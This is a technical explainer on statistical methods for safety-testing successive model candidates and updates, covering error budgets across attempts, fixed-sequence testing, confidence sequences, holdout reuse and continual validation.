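Suppose a team trains ten candidates in a row, each just over the threshold, and tests each one on fresh safety data with δ = 0.1. The chance that the tests reject all ten is about 0.9^10, or 35%, so the team has a 65% chance of releasing a model over the threshold. For N independent tests, that chance is 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out.

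Testing every candidate on the same safety data creates another problem, because the developers learn something about those prompts from each result, and the next candidate may fit quirks of those prompts. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes an analyst who looks for a combination of features that predicts an outcome, although none of the features is really related to it. The analyst tests the features one at a time, sees small correlations that are due to chance, and then combines all the features, giving each one the sign of its correlation.

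With 100 features, the combination will typically appear to be about 8 standard errors from zero. The usual correction for repeated testing, which divides an error probability of 0.05 among all 101 tests, does not prevent this mistake because it requires only 3.3 standard errors. A team could fool itself in the same way by trying 100 small changes to its training, measuring the average harm from each on the same safety prompts, and combining the changes that seemed to help.

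UMass therefore tells users that after an NSF result, the next safety test must use entirely new data. This removes the second fault but not the first.

### An error in the 2015 paper

Thomas and colleagues introduced Daedalus, an algorithm that adds a better policy to its approved list whenever one passes, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). They mistakenly wrote that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

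With δ = 0.05, the printed bound would limit the chance of error to 10% after any number of rounds. The correct bound is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee for a single round still holds.

The corrected figure comes from Boole's inequality, under which the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances, even if the events depend on one another. For independent tests, the smaller figure 1 − (1 − δ)^k applies, which is 40% after ten rounds. Thomas leaves open whether the smaller figure also holds for Daedalus, whose rounds share training data.

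### Dividing δ among the attempts

By Boole's inequality, a team that plans up to ten attempts can keep its chance of ever releasing a model over the limit to at most 10% if it tests each candidate on fresh data with δ = 0.01. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the t bound's allowance for chance 1.8 times as large. In the example with 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the allowance grows from 0.10 to 0.18. Getting it back to 0.10 takes 3.3 times the data, or about 13,200 prompts per attempt and 132,000 if the team uses all ten.

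The team has to fix the number of attempts in advance, because an eleventh would exceed the total. For an open-ended series, it can give attempt number j a share of δ/(j(j + 1)). The first attempt gets half of δ, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than δ. The table compares the two plans for a total δ of 0.1. The data columns show how much safety data an attempt needs to match the half-width of a single test at 0.1.

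| Attempt | δ with ten equal shares | Data needed | δ with shrinking shares | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 3.3 times | 0.05 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.3 times | 0.017 | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 0.01 | 3.3 times | 0.0083 | 3.5 times |
| 10 | 0.01 | 3.3 times | 0.0009 | 5.9 times |

With shrinking shares, a team that expects to succeed within two attempts needs less data. The data requirement also grows slowly, and the hundredth attempt needs only about 11 times as much as a single test. But the t bound is least reliable at the small values of δ left for later attempts, because the normal approximation is worst in the tails. A team that expects many attempts should use a bound that doesn't rely on that approximation.

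### Testing in a fixed order

A team with several finished candidates may not need to divide δ. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that tests them on the same data, each with the full δ.

1. Before looking at the safety data, the team puts the candidates in order, starting with the one most likely to be safe.
2. It tests them in that order and stops at the first failure.
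3. It may release any candidate that passed, such as the most helpful one.

This works because testing stops at the first failure, so the procedure can approve an unsafe model only if the first candidate in the order that is really over the limit passes its test. The probability of that is at most δ, however many candidates come later.

Models interpolated between a safe base model and a fine-tuned one have a natural testing order, starting with the model nearest the base. Suppose a team tests nine of them on 4,000 prompts with a threshold of 0, and the first three pass easily. The fourth averages −0.15 with a half-width of 0.10, so its upper bound is −0.05 and it passes. The fifth averages −0.02 and fails, so testing ends and the team can release the fourth. If the team had divided δ equally among all nine, the half-width would have been 0.18 and the fourth model would have failed too.

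Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, rather than at the first success as retrying does. It can't help a team whose only candidate has failed. If the order is poor, an early failure can also leave good candidates untested. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a variant that starts at several points in the order and divides δ among the starting points.

### Adding data after a near miss

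When a candidate's upper bound is just above the limit, the developers may want to collect more prompts and recalculate the bound. With an ordinary bound, each recalculation gives the model another chance to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated this with the exact binomial bound, a limit of 2% and a permitted error rate of 5%. When they recalculated the bound after every five samples, 33% of models whose true rate was exactly at the limit passed.

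A confidence sequence lets developers check the results repeatedly without losing the guarantee. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of intervals that is valid over an unlimited period. An ordinary 95% bound has a 95% chance of being correct at one sample size chosen in advance, while the bounds in a 95% confidence sequence have a 95% chance of all being correct, across every sample size. Developers can therefore stop testing whenever they like, including as soon as the candidate passes.

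In the same simulation, a confidence sequence passed 0.05% of the models at the limit, and a sequential test designed for one limit passed 3.3%. Both need more data than a fixed-size test. If no events occur, a fixed-size test can show that the rate is below 2% after 149 samples, the sequential test after 172 and the confidence sequence after 451. If the true rate is half the limit, the sequential test needs a median of 1,070 samples and the confidence sequence 2,340. Usama and Qadir counted changed decisions, but the arithmetic is the same for harmful responses.

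The betting test described earlier stays valid when developers keep testing, because its error limit covers the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ. With δ = 0.1, a candidate has not passed if one unit has grown to six after 4,000 prompts, but the developers can keep adding new prompts until the money reaches ten. For scores without a known range, *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) provides an approximate confidence sequence whose width depends on the variance, as the t bound's does.

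Developers have to choose a sequential method before they first look at the data. Switching to one after a failed t-test amounts to running two tests. The candidate also has to stay the same throughout, since further training produces a new candidate that needs its own share of δ.

### Using the same safety data again

Using fresh data for every attempt is safest, but not always necessary. In Nakkiran and Błasiok's method, a team may test new candidates on the same held-out data as long as it learns only whether each one passed and stops at the first success. If it tries up to s candidates, the chance of approving an unsafe one is at most s times the error rate of a single test, which is the same bound as for a list of s candidates fixed in advance.

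This method works even though the team reacts to each result, because every result is "fail" until a candidate passes. The team could therefore have listed in advance what it would try after one failure, two failures and so on, and the contents of the safety data cannot influence that list. The method fails if the team sees the scores, because scores depend on the particular prompts in the safety data.

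Ten attempts with 4,000-prompt precision would therefore take 13,200 prompts in total, instead of 13,200 each. Daedalus also uses this, emptying its test set after approving a policy but keeping it after a rejection. Continuing after an approval requires stricter tests. For up to k approvals, the multiplier becomes s^k, so a team that wants two approved models from ten attempts has to test each at δ/100.

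A bare "fail" gives the developers too little information for the diagnosis described in the previous section, which uses the average on the safety data. They must not see that average here, but an argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) allows a compromise in which they see a limited amount of information. If the results reported so far fit into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible histories. Dividing the error probability among all the tests those histories could lead to preserves the guarantee whichever history occurs.

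Suppose someone outside the team runs the tests and, after each failure, names one of three likely causes (too little data, a harmful candidate or an estimate that did not carry over). Ten attempts then allow 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^9 = 29,524 possible tests. Dividing δ = 0.1 among them leaves about 0.0000034 for each, which requires about 12 times the data of a single test, or 49,000 prompts. That is much more than pass/fail results require, but well under half of the 132,000 needed for fresh data every time. The normal approximation used in this calculation is especially doubtful at such a small probability, so in practice the team would need a stricter bound and more data.

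Dwork and colleagues also developed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which can return numbers. It compares an average on the training data with the same average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, the analyst has overfitted, and Thresholdout returns a figure with noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of overfitted questions grows no faster than the square of that size. Nakkiran and Błasiok object that an unrestricted search may quickly reach this limit by producing many overfitted proposals.

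None of these methods helps once the developers have read the candidate's responses to the safety prompts, because those responses reveal far more than a few bits of information. Developers who want to study failures closely should use held-out candidate data and leave the safety data unread.

### What may change after a rejection

Developers can freely change the training data, the method or the base model, as long as the next test has its own share of δ and suitable data. Changing the test itself requires more care.

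The candidate in the previous section that averaged −0.05 on the safety data, with a half-width of 0.10, failed because its upper bound of +0.05 exceeded the threshold of 0. The developers can still report, with 90% confidence, that its average harm is at most 0.05. They didn't use the threshold to calculate the bound, so comparing the bound with a different threshold afterwards doesn't change that confidence level. The candidate still missed the original limit, and whoever set that limit has to decide whether 0.05 is acceptable.

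This works only for a single test. If the developers tested ten candidates and reported the lowest of the ten bounds, they would first have to divide δ by ten. It also requires a method that produces a bound, because a test designed for one limit supports no claim about others. Usama and Qadir had not recorded their limit in advance, so they divided δ by 16 to cover four candidates and four possible limits.

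Loosening δ after seeing the data is not valid. With δ = 0.3, the half-width in the example shrinks to 0.04, the bound falls to −0.01 and the candidate passes. But a team that tries 0.1 first and 0.3 if that fails will approve a candidate just over the limit about 30% of the time, so its real failure probability was 0.3 from the start. A team willing to loosen δ as far as necessary would approve any candidate with an observed average below the threshold, which happens about half the time for a candidate just over the limit.

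Developers may also discover that the cost model was faulty or the labelling policy unclear. Correcting either is sensible, but they should test the next candidate on fresh prompts, using the corrected measure. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the measure until the old responses passed.

### Approving an endless series of updates

Deployed models now change so often that the series of tests may never end. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) proposed a way to limit the chance of ever approving a bad version. They studied AI systems that analyse data and decide, for example, whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. The harm they wanted to limit was how often a system gives a false positive, such as declaring two drugs equivalent when they are not.

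Their method, continual validation, freezes each proposed version before drawing any test data. It then simulates datasets in which a positive decision would be wrong, and computes an exact upper bound on the version's error rate. If the bound is too high in any simulated scenario, the current version stays in use. Update r receives a share of δ proportional to 1/r², much like the shrinking shares above. The chance of ever deploying a version over the limit is then at most δ, even if an AI system designs each update using the results of earlier tests.

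In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update per round for ten rounds. For each approval method, Sun and colleagues repeated this 20 times with an analyst of drug studies and 20 times with an analyst of product experiments. The table shows the share of runs that ever deployed a version with a false positive rate above 5%.

| Rule for approving updates | Drug studies | Product experiments |
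|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 60% |
| Approve if performance improves | 100% | 95% |
| Test on the same benchmark each time | 20% | 0% |
| Learn then Test, on a list fixed in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Learn then Test was safe but could not be used to test new ideas. Analysts using it had 52% and 80% of the statistical power (the ability to detect real effects) of an ideal procedure that knew each version's error rate. With continual validation, they had 82% and 96%. In one run, Claude proposed checking a product experiment every day, which raised the false positive rate to 17%. After that proposal was rejected, Claude designed a stricter rule for stopping early, and the final version had a false positive rate of 4.3%.

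These analysts can use a simulator to generate unlimited fresh data with known answers, which developers of a chat model cannot do. Those developers could generate prompts automatically, but the guarantee would then cover only prompts of that kind. The analysts' guarantee was also limited to the scenarios they simulated. In 24 of 690 additional drug-study checks, the false positive rate may have been above 5%, though it never exceeded 5.8%.

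When fresh data are scarce, a benchmark can also be reused with error control. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) introduces REUSE, a framework for this. In experiments with self-improving agents, it reduced the share of approved changes that were not real improvements from as much as 20.7% to zero, and final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) likewise counts each change an agent makes to itself against a fixed error budget. Its main results measure how many programming tasks the agent solved, so they provide little evidence about how often unsafe changes are approved.

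### Reusing the data that selected a model

Developers often pick the best of several models on a validation set, fine-tune it, and then test whether the result is an improvement. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, November 2026) shows that reusing the validation data for this test can be safe. The usual advice is to compare the two models on fresh examples instead, because luck has probably inflated the original model's validation score.

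If the old model's score is too high by luck, the new model's gain over it looks too small, which makes a false approval less likely. Chen and Li prove that under certain conditions their test wrongly approves an update at most 5% of the time. The test counts the examples that only the new model gets right and those that only the old model gets right, and approves the update if the first count is larger than coin flips would plausibly produce.

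Reuse also saves work, because the old model's answers already exist. Generating 256 new answers allows 256 comparisons on the old data but only 128 on fresh data, where both models must answer. In an experiment on classifying bank customers' questions, reuse approved 22 of 24 helpful updates and none of 24 harmful ones. A fresh test with the same number of new answers approved 21 helpful updates and no harmful ones. The advantage was clearer in an earlier set of 112 beneficial updates, where reuse approved 88% and the fresh test 77%.

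The proof requires developers to fix the training recipe for every possible winner before they see the validation data. A team that revises its recipe after a rejection breaks this condition, so the proof does not justify retesting on the same prompts. The proof also covers only one update, and errors can still accumulate over a series of updates.

### Certifying where an update changed the model

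In another November paper, Usama and Qadir give a method for checking whether an update changed the model only where it was supposed to. Before training, the developers declare the region of inputs the update is meant to change, such as medical questions, and publish a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can alter it later. They then run the old and new models on the same inputs and count the changed decisions outside the region, which they call leakage. This requires no labels, whereas DISCERN would need them for an update meant to change many decisions.

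Ordinary updates caused widespread leakage, meaning changes to decisions they were not meant to affect. One update taught Qwen2.5-7B to file science and technology news under business, but it also changed 21.8% of decisions outside news classification, partly because the model had learned a rule about answer letters instead of news topics. A training penalty for departing from the old model's decisions on other multiple-choice questions reduced the leakage to 1.6% and kept the intended change. With this penalty, a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled inputs were enough to show that leakage was below 5% for most updates.

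The certified limits for each update can be added to give a limit for a series of updates. After four ordinary updates in a row, 19% of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared regions differed from the original model's. When every update included the penalty, 4.3% differed, and the certified limit was 12%. Adding the limits makes the total loose, and after enough updates it would reach 100% and no longer guarantee anything.

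Usama and Qadir also work out when a series of updates can share one set of audit data. Sharing requires no further correction only if no decision about training or release depended on those data. Otherwise, the number of possible histories multiplies at each step. With four candidates per step and the option of keeping the old model, the fourth step's share of the error probability must be divided by 5^4, or 625.

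A certificate of this kind cannot replace a safety test, because a changed decision may be better or worse, but it could help preserve an earlier test result. If the old model passed a safety test and at most 2% of decisions changed outside the region, the rate of harmful decisions there has risen by at most two percentage points. This does not yet extend to open-ended chat, where running the same model on differently grouped inputs changed the substance of 11–21% of its responses, and no update qualified for a certificate.

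### Withholding single answers instead of rejecting a model

All the methods so far accept or reject a whole model. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, May 2026) instead accepts or rejects individual answers. It leaves the model in use and withholds answers whose confidence is too low, so that the error rate among released answers stays near or below a limit.

The model answers each question five times, and its confidence score is based on how often the answers agree. The method runs a separate betting test for each of 15 possible cut-offs on this score. A cut-off becomes available once its test has gathered enough evidence that the answers released at that cut-off would meet the limit. The method uses the most permissive available cut-off and releases no answers until there is one. Because betting tests remain valid whenever they are checked, the model can continue training between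 rounds, as long as each round's score is fixed before that round's result is known.

In 480 simulated runs on eight benchmarks, the error rate among released answers never exceeded the limit. On medical exam questions, where the model was wrong 31.5% of the time and the limit was 20%, the method released 39% of answers, and 11% of those were wrong. In 100 further runs based on models that kept training during use, the error rate again stayed within the limit, and the method released at least half of the answers.

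The method did less well when Khosravi and Huo deliberately arranged the questions in difficult orders. No run broke the limit, but in 9 of the 16 settings the method released nothing. Withholding individual answers can therefore leave the user with no output, as NSF does. The abstract's claim that the method avoids total refusal in every setting is wrong for these tests.

The method also needs a fixed automatic check of whether each answer was acceptable. Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect checks, such as a language model acting as judge, to later work. If a reliable check is available before release, the operator could block every answer that fails it, so the method is most useful when the result arrives after release. Questions whose answers are withheld need a fallback, such as the base model, and the guarantee on released answers does not cover the fallback's answers.
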